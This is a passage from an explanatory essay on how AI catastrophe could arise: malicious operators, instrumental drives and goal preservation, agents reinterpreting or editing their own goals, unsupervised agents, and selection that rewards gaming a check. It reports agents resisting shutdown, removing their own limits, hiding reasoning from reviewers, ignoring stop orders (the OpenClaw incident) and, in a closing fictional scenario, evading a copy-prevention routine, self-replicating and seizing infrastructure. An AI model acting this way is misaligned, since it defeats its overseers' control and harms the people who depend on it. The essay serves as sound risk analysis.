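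To illustrate the effect on risk, they started from estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided a loss-of-control catastrophe into steps. Each probability below assumes that people build AGI and that the earlier steps hold.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Small reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building safe AGI is much harder than building unsafe AGI that performs as well | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
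| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The final figures follow from the reductions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed. In the "large reduction" column, they divided three of Carlsmith's numbers by ten, two and ten, which lowers the risk by a factor of 200. The examples are a good reason to expect fewer failures of the Lego kind, but they don't show that language agents no longer depend on reward functions, because training with rewards also shapes the model that interprets the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention that models trained on human approval tend to adjust their answers to fit users' likely opinions.

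Goldstein has since questioned whether alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, will succeed. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend several challenges to alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. They were replying to Svarc, who finds it plausible in *Defending Alignment* (2025) that alignment will succeed. Goldstein's two positions are compatible, since language agents could be safer than the alternatives and still be dangerous. But if AI systems form goals of their own, the first premise is false.

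### Easy for malicious people too

If an operator can give an agent a goal by writing a sentence, so can someone who wants to do harm. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) accepts that language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, but points out that some of those intentions are harmful. Yum concludes that language agents make harmful AI systems more likely, and that this danger probably outweighs the benefits.

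Armies, governments that want to control their populations, and criminal groups already have strong incentives to build such systems. They can also move quickly, while a system for detecting cancer has to pass tests and win approval. Some of the harm they could do, such as releasing a bioweapon, might be irreversible. Even making an agent's plans readable could help them. Yum suggests that an organisation might hesitate to develop a bioweapon with AI for fear of an unintended error, but go ahead if it could check the agent's reasoning.

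Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agreed that there may be a trade-off but was not convinced that language agents would do more harm than good. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, would probably arrive whether or not anyone solved alignment. The list also omits catastrophe from loss of control, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Yum had argued that misaligned systems often produce harmless results, such as a badly translated name. Kirk-Giannini replied that the worry is about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended.

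If language agents cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 1.9%, as in the table, Yum would have to show that they raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe by more than about 8 percentage points to conclude that they make people less safe overall. (This assumes that the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad and that only one of them can happen.) Neither philosopher estimates that increase. On either account, the more reliably agents do what people intend, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from people with harmful intentions. The view that instructions are the main danger could therefore become more accurate as alignment improves.

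### It takes only one person

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that once people know how to build a superintelligent AI, the fastest route to disaster is for someone to build one with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. He lists anger, hatred and psychotic episodes among the possible causes. People who want to destroy humanity have done limited damage so far because they are fairly rare and generally lack the means to cause a global catastrophe. A public recipe for a rogue AI, along with affordable hardware, would give them the means. By contrast, a nuclear bomb requires enormous capital and expertise, and destroys only a city or region.

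Bengio noted that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and that hackers could probably write their own standing instructions for open models. In 2023 Bengio did not think any AI was capable of carrying out genocidal orders. The same essay describes instrumental goals that could lead to a catastrophe without such an order.

ChaosGPT made the scenario easier to imagine. The Center for AI Safety called it an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which one reckless person can decide the outcome for everyone because many people can each act alone. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a 2023 forum post, suggests that if AI destroys the world, human instruction is as likely to be the cause as an instrumental goal. It also predicts that somebody will tell agents to keep improving themselves. That person might only be curious or want a better product.

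Some arithmetic with invented numbers explains why the rarity of malice offers limited protection. Suppose there are N = 10 million operators, and a share m of one in a million would order a catastrophe. That leaves N × m = 10 people. If each has an independent chance s of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^(N × m)

If s is 0.001, P is about 1%. If s is 0.1, P is about 65%.

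When the risk is small, doubling any of the three terms roughly doubles it. But the argument depends most on s, because malicious operators pose no risk, however many there are, if none of them can succeed. In April 2023, when ChaosGPT produced two tweets, s was practically zero. If better agents raise s a hundredfold, the share of operators who are malicious would have to fall a hundredfold to keep the risk the same.

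The formula treats the attempts as independent, but the same safeguard might stop all ten people or none of them. In that case, with s at 0.1, the chance of at least one success would be 10% instead of 65%, but if one attempt succeeded, all ten would. The formula also uses the same s for everyone, although the people who most want to kill may be among the least able to.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI will remove this last protection. In a passage from his *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, a "disturbed loner" gains the capability of a virologist with a doctorate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes passages in which he names biology as the area of greatest concern and suggests that unskilled attackers might benefit most from AI. He also mentions evidence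 that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If so, some attackers already have part of the skill that AI would give them, and s would increase less for them.

### When the agent edits its own goal

The first premise fits ChaosGPT well, because a user typed in its five goals. It fits less well when an agent writes some of its own guiding text, which happens even in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example. In that example, researchers gave each agent in a simulated town called Smallville a written backstory that included its goals. The agents then used a language model to write generalisations about their own values and relationships, and these notes influenced their later plans.

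An agent that can edit its system prompt can also give itself new goals. Suppose the invoice agent's prompt tells it to help the accounts team. After several suppliers complain about late payment, the agent adds the line "Make sure no invoice stays unpaid." Months later, it treats this line as a standing order and looks for a way to make payments itself. No person supplied that goal, although the agent derived it from one that a person did. AI alignment writer Seth Herd similarly warned in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that an agent could misinterpret its starting goals or lose them among its subgoals, and that its behaviour would shift over time if it kept learning.

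A defender of the premise could answer that an agent that understands its original goal will make only sensible edits. But every edit would then have to be faithful to that goal, because each one builds on the last. A defender could also answer that people can still read the edited text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on this when they considered whether a model might secretly pursue its own goals. They reasoned that a model with fixed weights could follow a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret.

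They also assumed that the model doesn't know that its outputs control an agent and has no information about how the agent works. That assumption is false for Hyperagents, which gives the model the location of its own code, and for an ordinary agent whose prompt describes its role and tools. Readable text still helps, but only if someone reads it and understands what it will lead to. An operator can also prevent the agent from changing its main goal, but then the first premise holds only for agents whose operators have done so.

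Safety training poses a deeper problem for the premise that an agent's goals come only from its instructions. A model that refuses its operator's destructive order is also guided by its training. If training can instil a limit that is absent from the current instructions, it might also instil an aim that nobody wanted. People who rely on refusals to stop malicious users therefore cannot also hold this premise.

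### When the instruction is vague

Bengio imagines asking an AI to fix climate change. Because the instructions aren't clear enough about what counts as harm, the AI designs a virus that kills much of the human population. Defenders of the second premise can reply that the request doesn't mean this in ordinary language, and that a capable model would know that. But knowing what the operator meant does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

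Developers do train models to act on human instructions. Looking back on the 2023 predictions, Herd thought this was the greatest advantage of language agents. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident that making AI follow instructions would be easy, but more confident that developers would try. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets a more modest standard, under which an AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it meets. According to the essay, an AI with long-term aims might still find a harmful route that its other principles don't block.

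The premise is hardest to defend for situations unlike those in training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers agents whose developers tell them to prevent an AI takeover and, in the extreme case, let them do whatever they want. Such agents could themselves take over, so safety depends on whether they keep following instructions properly when they have powers they never had in training. The post calls it "at least plausible" that they would, which is much less confidence than the premise needs.

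Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a difficult case of their own. An agent in charge of a submersible is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They admit there is a real danger that the agent would keep mining, and add that a human might do the same. The comparison is fair, but the case still counts against the premise, because the instruction was harmless and clear for every situation its author had in mind, and its ordinary meaning doesn't determine what the agent should do in this one.

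People can also supply a dangerous goal without malice. Yum's examples include someone who gives a reckless order while drunk, and a well-meaning person who has an AI support a political party without realising that malicious people lead it. Defenders of the view can count the drunken order in its favour, because a person supplied the goal. But if they count every instruction that turns out badly, the view becomes true by definition. A more useful test is whether a sensible reader who knew what the operator knew would have seen the danger before the agent acted. Such a reader would have seen it in the drunken order but not in the mining order.

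### Limits on access and requests

If people are the source of the danger, each term in the formula suggests a remedy. Some of Bengio's proposals, such as better mental health care, education that encourages compassion, and less inequality, would reduce m, the share of people who want to cause a catastrophe. These would be worthwhile anyway, but they would work slowly and could never bring m to zero.

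Restricting access would reduce N. Yum doubts that this can work for long, because hackers can steal code and insiders already have access to it. Malicious users can also pretend to be responsible until they pass the checks. Bengio favoured a broader restriction, a ban on giving autonomy to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Agents built on such systems are now widely used.

Refusals and screening would reduce s. Suppose a provider's screening stops 99 out of 100 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. For the ten malicious operators with an s of 0.1, the yearly risk falls from 65% to about 1%. But if two of the ten run an open model on their own computers, where the provider can't screen their requests, the risk is about 20%, almost all of it from those two.

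The request may not reveal a malicious purpose either. Yum cites a journalist who, in 2023, could not get ChatGPT to write a phishing email but easily obtained a convincing technical support note that urged her editor to install an update. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed checking an agent's plans as well. A separate model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for danger and block the agent if a plan failed, or the agent could be allowed to act only when ten copies of its model recommended the same plan. Neither check would be reliable if the agent could edit it.

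The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), accepts that some AI systems will obey bad instructions. He thinks society can cope if the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI serves responsible people, and if work on defence gives defenders the advantage over attackers. This would lower s without anyone having to control every user.

Barak also worries about governments, because a human official might expose illegal surveillance or refuse to launch a nuclear weapon, while a perfectly obedient AI would not. Barak's remedies include keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and requiring government AI to put the constitution and other laws first. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes a related danger, in which AI that follows orders spreads to many owners and whoever attacks first probably wins. There might be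 few such owners, but each would have a much higher s than a lone attacker. A provider's screening would not stop them, because they would control the model.

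## The view that harmless instructions are enough

Screening out harmful requests can prevent a catastrophe only if the catastrophe starts with such a request. Some researchers think it could start with an ordinary one, such as an instruction to play good chess or compare product reviews. There are two separate arguments for this view.

In the instrumental argument, the danger comes from the task, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek money or computing power and to stay switched on. In the argument from intrinsic goals, the danger comes from unwanted aims left over from training, which the agent begins to follow when it reasons about what its goals really are.

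If either argument is correct, far more operators matter. In the earlier example, ten malicious operators out of 10 million produced a yearly risk of about 1% when each had a one in a thousand chance of success. If harmless instructions are enough, all 10 million operators count, and a chance of only one in a billion each produces the same 1%. (As before, this treats the risks as independent, although most operators would be using the same few models.)

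### Omohundro's chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) rejects the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. It argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A drive in this sense is a course of action that helps with almost any goal, not a feeling.

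In a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) explains the other drives in the same way. More resources might help the robot play better, copies of itself could play more games, and better algorithms would improve its play. The robot should also resist any change to its goal that would mean less chess.

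Self-modification matters especially in this argument because an improvement to the robot's algorithms helps it in every later game. A mistake that altered its goal would also last, so Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely and spell out their goals before changing anything. He thought it hopeless to forbid the changes, because a system that could not modify its own code might build other agents to run the modified version, or add a layer on top of itself and change that instead. The scaffold around a frozen language model is roughly this kind of layer.

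Omohundro also expected self-improvement to turn almost any system into a consistent maximiser. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off. A system that examined itself would have a reason to remove such loops from its preferences. According to a theorem in economics, an agent with no weaknesses of this kind behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

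The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in general form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's categories as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open. An agent that pursues cognitive enhancement has a reason to rewrite itself, but if it also wants to keep its goals intact, it has a reason to be careful about which parts it rewrites.

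Bengio applies this reasoning to agents whose goals come from people. The simplest scenario in that essay is a malicious user, but an agent with a well-meaning operator also has to work out its own subgoals, and being able to understand and control its surroundings helps with many of them. An AI might turn most of the planet into computing infrastructure to pursue its goal better. A military AI told to destroy an enemy's computer systems might decide it needs more experience and data, and treat the enemy population as an obstacle. Bengio thinks this could happen even if the instructions ban large-scale harm, because the AI may interpret them differently from the people who wrote them.

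Bengio also compares such an agent to a company. Society wants companies to supply useful goods without doing harm, but instructs them to maximise profit within the law, which is easier to measure. Some companies then pollute because the fine costs less than stopping, and some lobby to change the law. Lobbying is the closest parallel to self-modification, since the company is helping to rewrite its own instructions. The comparison makes the argument less speculative, because companies pollute without anyone having to order it. But companies consist of people who can object or resign, and the harm companies do has usually stopped well short of catastrophe.

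### An agent told to bake cookies

When ChaosGPT appeared with its destructive goals, some people argued that Auto-GPT would be just as dangerous if its user told it to bake cookies or make people smile. They said the danger comes from how hard an agent optimises, whatever its goal.

An agent whose only aim is to maximise the chance that it has baked a dozen cookies might be 99% sure of success once the cookies are in the tin. It could then count them again, install a camera, buy a second oven in case the first batch is faulty, and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished checking. Each step raises the chance slightly, and the goal doesn't specify when the agent should stop.

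The comparison with ChaosGPT holds only for an agent this extreme. An agent that stops when the result is good enough never reaches the dangerous steps. For agents in between, the goal still matters a lot, because a weapon is directly useful for destroying humanity but helps an agent bake cookies only after it has run out of easier steps. The cookie argument therefore shows that a harmless goal can be dangerous, but not that all goals are equally dangerous for the agents people use.

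### Are agents single-minded enough?

The main objection to the instrumental argument is that today's models are not strict maximisers. In a passage quoted in *On the adolescence of technology*, Amodei calls it a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Amodei writes that researchers have seen something different in practice.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It splits a model's error into two parts:

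error = bias² + variance

A model that always answers C to a multiple-choice question whose answer is A has a bias, while one that switches unpredictably among B, C and D has variance. Failures caused by high bias look like steady pursuit of the wrong goal, and those caused by high variance look more like industrial accidents. In an artificial test environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger. If powerful agents fail mostly because of variance, few of them will carry out a long plan to seize resources.

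Even a perfect maximiser might not behave like the chess robot. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's preferences and well-being. Staying switched on may help with one goal and conflict with another, so nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have. Anyone who concludes that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe has to assume that the agents place no value on human welfare or that other goals often outweigh it.

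Other philosophers question the instrumental convergence thesis itself. According to *The Veto Variable*, Gallow found that randomly chosen desires make certain choices more likely without guaranteeing them. Sharadin (2024) argues that two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal both undermine the worrying conclusions people draw from the thesis.

Some of these objections have good replies. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steve Byrnes accepts that a language model produces a given output almost entirely because a person would produce it in similar circumstances. But he expects later systems, with a design closer to the human brain, to choose an output because it serves a plan they want to carry out. If so, we can learn little about those systems from current models. A mere tendency can also be dangerous when millions of agents have it, and *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller,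 Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found instrumental behaviour in 5.1% of low-stakes test runs. But neither reply explains why an agent that also values human welfare would let a catastrophe happen, so Thorstad's objection still stands.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals when they modify themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this claim into mathematics and found that it depends on how the agent judges the future. In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose the utility function u that it will use from then on. It values each choice by the utility it expects afterwards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

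Q = E[u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + …]

Here h₁ is everything that has happened up to the end of the next step, h₂ is everything up to the end of the step after that, and so on. The formula does not specify whether the agent scores the future with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It also does not specify whether the agent takes into account that it will act differently once it has changed.

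Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten games remain and, for simplicity, later games count as much as earlier ones. If the agent keeps its function, it will win six games. If it changes the function, it will stop trying and win only one, but the new function will score all ten games as 1.

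| How the agent judges the two options | Keep | Change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present function, expecting to act differently after a change ("realistic") | 6 | 1 | Keep |
| By the function it will have in future ("hedonistic") | 6 | 10 | Change |
| By its present function, overlooking that it will act differently ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in general. A hedonistic agent does best by its own standard if it gives itself a utility function that any outcome satisfies, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to enjoy the result. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between the options. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, but each new version will satisfy the original utility function as well as the original agent would have.

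This protection applies even if the designers chose the wrong function, so a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The result therefore supports the instrumental argument, because an agent whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to keep it that way.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In an online discussion with the same title, a critic imagines Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue but will lose interest before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. If she doesn't press it, leaving the wall unpainted on the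 second day frustrates none of her goals, because she no longer wants it blue. The critic argues that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button.

The realistic agent reasons as the critic does. But even if the critic is wrong about rationality, developers may build agents that protect their own goals. Another participant in the discussion thinks this is likely, because people roughly behave this way and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that doesn't.

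The theorem also requires an agent that never makes a suboptimal choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that sometimes make choices worse than the best by up to a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value such an agent loses could be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

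With γ at 0.9, the most value an agent can expect from any point onwards is 10. If ε is 0.01, the worst-case loss starts at a thousandth of that, passes 1 by step 45 and reaches the full 10 by step 67. It grows because discounting makes a large loss far in the future count for very little today, so it falls within the agent's margin of error.

An agent that optimises perfectly but whose utility function is also off by 0.01 would lose at most 0.2, however often it modified itself. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and their model has no mechanism for people to correct the agent. But they do show that the guarantee of Everitt and colleagues does not hold for agents that make small errors, as every real agent does.

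### When the goal is a line in a file

The theorem applies even less well to a language model agent, whose goals are readable text, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out. No part of the program has to calculate how much an edit to that text would set back the old goals, so the agent considers this only if the model happens to reason about it.

The agent may not recognise an edit as a change of goal. Suppose the invoice agent's prompt says "Total the invoices in this folder and open nothing outside it", and the agent shortens this to "Total the invoices" to save space. It has removed its own limit and is now in the same position as the ignorant agent. Omohundro did mention that a system might delete parts of its utility function if they took up too much storage, but thought this unlikely to matter. An agent with limited room in its prompt, however, often has a reason to make such cuts.

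Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows what each modification will do. Agents that rewrite their scaffolds often don't know this. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced many broken agents, which it discarded.

After an edit, the next session starts from the new text. Unless the agent kept a copy of the old line, it cannot notice that anything is missing. Other agents or people may also be able to edit the file, whereas in the mathematical model only the agent changes its function.

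Even if an operator protects the goal text from every edit, training may lead the agent to pursue a different goal.

### When an agent reasons about its goals

Herd develops this possibility in the 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. Herd imagines "SuperClaude", a future agent about as capable as a smart, focused person, with some long-term memory. It is helpful, honest and kind, and has no hidden aim in its weights.

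A user asks SuperClaude to evaluate a product. It divides the work into subgoals, such as separating real reviews from fake ones, and after each subgoal it checks what that step was for, because an agent that loses track of its purpose wastes effort. When it finishes, it will usually hand over the results, but it might also check why it was following the user's request at all.

Herd thinks a capable agent would have a reason to ask what its goals are. Developers want the user's request to be the agent's highest goal, but its behaviour ultimately depends on its weights, and nobody knows exactly what goals those weights imply. An agent that misunderstands its goals will pursue them badly, so clarifying them seems to be part of doing the job well.

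The agent might conclude something harmless, such as that its goal is to follow instructions. It might instead decide that "following instructions" only ever meant continuing from earlier text, and that it can write such text without any people. Or it might rank harmlessness above everything else and conclude that it should force people to be safe. All three interpretations could fit its behaviour in training, where they rarely led to different actions. They imply different actions when the agent considers situations that training never covered, such as running the world.

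It matters whether the intended goal is more probable than all these other readings combined, even though Herd does not claim that any one of them is likely. If there is a 40% chance that the model learned the intended goal and a 6% chance that it learned each of ten others, the intended goal is by far the most likely, but the model has probably learned something else. Herd calls this kind of counting very inexact.

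One objection is that language models understand what people mean, so a model that knows what its developers meant by "helpful" and "harmless" should arrive at that meaning when it reflects. Herd replies that a model could understand niceness perfectly and still conclude that niceness is not its main goal. A kind ten-year-old will probably still be kind at twenty, but Herd attributes this partly to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that language models lack.

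Developers have spent enormous effort on training models to follow instructions, and that training could still be strong enough to survive a model's reflection on it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't reason themselves out of thirst. Yet hunger strikers do act against one of the strongest human drives because of a goal they reasoned their way to.

Herd also doubts that ordinary training makes a model much better at keeping its goals than the training tasks require. A model that often changed goals in the middle of a task would fail, and training would correct it. As the model stopped doing this, the corrections would stop too, so its habit of sticking to a goal might be only just strong enough for the situations in training. The same training rewards careful reasoning about subgoals, which is not sharply distinct from questioning the main goal.

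Self-modification makes such a conclusion more dangerous, because an agent that can save the conclusion in its notes or system prompt may need to reach it only once. Herd once hoped that repeated prompts would keep an agent on its assigned goal, but now suspects that a capable agent might dismiss them as outside interference.

The evidence for this argument is thin. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that tested it directly and relied on anecdotes. In long conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes took on a persona called Nova, which claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. Herd also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 at length about its goals. Claude could follow most of the argument but needed a lot of prodding, and at one point suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. The users' questions may have produced much of this behaviour, so it is weak evidence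 that an agent would change its goals while doing ordinary work.

### Safer goals, less agency and reviewed edits

Most people who hold this view do not think it rules out useful AI. Omohundro calls for a science of how goal-driven systems behave and an engineering discipline for designing safe goals. Everitt and colleagues recommend building agents that can predict the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goals. This would help only if the goals were good from the start, because such agents would resist correction.

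Bengio would rather avoid giving AI any goals where possible. The safest AI he can imagine has no agency and offers only a scientific understanding of the world for people to use. He also warns against giving AI anything like a survival instinct. The drawback is that an AI without agency would not take actions, which is what people want agents for. Milder remedies have drawbacks too. Thorstad finds that existing technical methods for making agents accept shutdown considerably reduce the agents' performance, and he wants better evidence of the danger before developers accept that loss.

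Herd's proposals are closer to how agents work now. Before an agent uses a tool or changes its goals or memory, a fresh copy of the model could review the step against a constitution written by people, with more scrutiny for more important decisions. Developers could also provoke reasoning about goals during training, to see where it leads and correct it. Herd expects such measures to delay the problem but not prevent it indefinitely, because companies will cut corners and a capable agent may learn to hide its reasoning from the reviewer. Even a delay could be valuable if people used the time and the agents to find a more durable solution.

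## The view that no dangerous goal is needed

The arguments so far all attribute a dangerous aim to either a person or a machine. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks it is a mistake to look for one. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test, and news reports described AI as having "gone rogue". In *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* (2026), Newport instead blamed OpenAI's sloppiness and dismissed the idea that a language model might develop malicious intent as nonsensical. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

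### A plausible plan that nobody checks

Newport made the case most fully that August, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* A language model learns to guess missing words in existing texts, so it produces text that could plausibly have appeared among them. Plausible text may still break human norms, which is why a chatbot will invent a quotation that sounds right. Developers try to correct this with further training, but Newport considers this too crude to teach a complicated set of values.

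In a chatbot the problem is only annoying, but an agent's scaffold carries out whatever the model proposes, sometimes for days with nobody watching. Newport gives the example of a request to hack into a test server. A junior engineer would understand that the purpose is to assess the server's security, and would never steal the answers to the test instead. A language model may well plan to steal them, perhaps because its training included many riddles with unexpected solutions. Errors can also build up over thousands of steps, which Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* compares to a game of telephone in which a program acts on every garbled message.

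Newport likens such an agent to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars, nobody would say it had gone rogue, because everyone knows dogs are unpredictable. Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and let it run unwatched for days. Like the argument about malicious users, this view blames people, but for carelessness rather than malice.

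In September, three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity this decade, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Newport's reply, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, narrowed the charge to agents with four properties:

- They have powerful hacking tools.
- Their model no longer refuses dangerous requests.
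- Their scaffold places few limits on the commands it will run.
- They run for a long time without supervision, and their scaffold never lets them give up.

Millions of programmers use agents that lack this combination. According to Newport, OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of such use and found no high-severity incidents.

An agent that rewrites its scaffold could acquire some of these properties by itself. While trying to finish an ordinary task, it might add a tool or delete a list of forbidden commands that kept causing errors. Newport mentions reports that companies let agents update parts of their own code, but treats this as another example of recklessness.

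Newport doubts that language models can lead to superintelligence, so he expects both halves of the title *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* to prove true, with "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". That doubt is the weakest part of the case. One reader replied that models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Another pointed out that large numbers of fast agents could do immense harm to banking or communications without being superintelligent.

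An accident with OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant agent, fits Newport's account well. According to Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. The inbox apparently exceeded the agent's memory limit, so the agent lost track of her instruction and began deleting emails. It kept going when she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) uses the term "genie" behaviour for failures that occur when a user and an AI system are both trying to cooperate, and distinguishes them from attacks in which someone tricks the system.

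### When a score does the choosing

Yue's agent made a mistake once, but a process that keeps and copies whatever scores best can turn such a mistake into a lasting trait. As *The Selfish Machine* explains, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet all three.

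Agents that rewrite themselves can easily meet the conditions for evolution by selection, because edits create variety, copies inherit the edited code, and the system copies agents based on their scores. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes most of this in its definition, which requires a signal that guides changes towards better performance and an agent that doesn't need human approval for each step.

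Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of the invoice agent and gives each one 100 invoices, of which 60 are clear and 40 are hard to read. Every copy totals the clear ones correctly, but because of earlier edits, the copies handle the rest in three different ways. Most leave them for a person and score 60%. Some guess, and an automatic check accepts 15 of the guesses, for a score of 75%. A few contain a carelessly worded rule that marks unreadable invoices as duplicates, and the check accepts 30 of these markings, for a score of 90%.

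After each round, a program creates the next 1,000 copies in proportion to the scores. If x is a variant's share of the copies, f its score and f̄ the average score, its share in the next round is

x′ = x × f / f̄

| Round | Leave for a person | Guess | Mark as duplicates | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 9% | 1% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| 10 | 39% | 36% | 25% | 73% |
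| 20 | 2% | 19% | 79% | 87% |

The average score rises by 25 points, yet each agent still handles only 60 invoices correctly, and more suppliers go unpaid. The operator wants correct totals, and no agent needs to intend to cheat suppliers. One badly worded line is enough to cause this harm because the check rewards it.

The rule takes ten rounds to reach a quarter of the copies because it starts out rare. An agent that chose its own edits could read the scores and adopt the rule at once. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) raises the concern that self-improving AI may reach sooner whatever a mistaken measure rewards, without correcting the mistake.

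*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) extends the same mathematics to AI systems that design their successors. People control how much computing power each design receives, but not which successors it proposes. Scores need not rise in this model, since each design might produce a worse one. But they converge on the highest reachable value if scores have an upper limit and every design has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of exact copies.

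If f adds real ability and success at deceiving human evaluators, selection increases both. Harris assumes no intention to deceive and treats successors as the mechanical output of a program. In the model, disaster can occur even as f reaches its maximum if a design's possible harm has no limit. But the model leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them adapt their designs to what people or other systems do.

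*The Selfish Machine* objects that people plan the selection of AI systems intelligently, so even a ruthless market may not favour selfish ones. It accepts that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, a position Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates. The objection is a good reply to the claim that competition will breed machines bent on their own survival. It is weaker against the invoice example, in which the harmful rule isn't selfish and spreads because of a measure the operator chose.

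### From accident to catastrophe

In one fictional scenario, such an accident spreads worldwide. Open-source developers build an agent that rewrites its scaffold to raise its average score on tests such as chess and mathematics problems. They add a routine to stop it from running copies of itself. The agent treats the routine's error message as a bug, works around it with the help of another model, and copies itself until the server is full. Some copies reach other servers, and as people hunt them down, the hardest to find survive. Online services, supply chains and electricity begin to fail. One agent then offers to restore order and ends up in control of most technical infrastructure.

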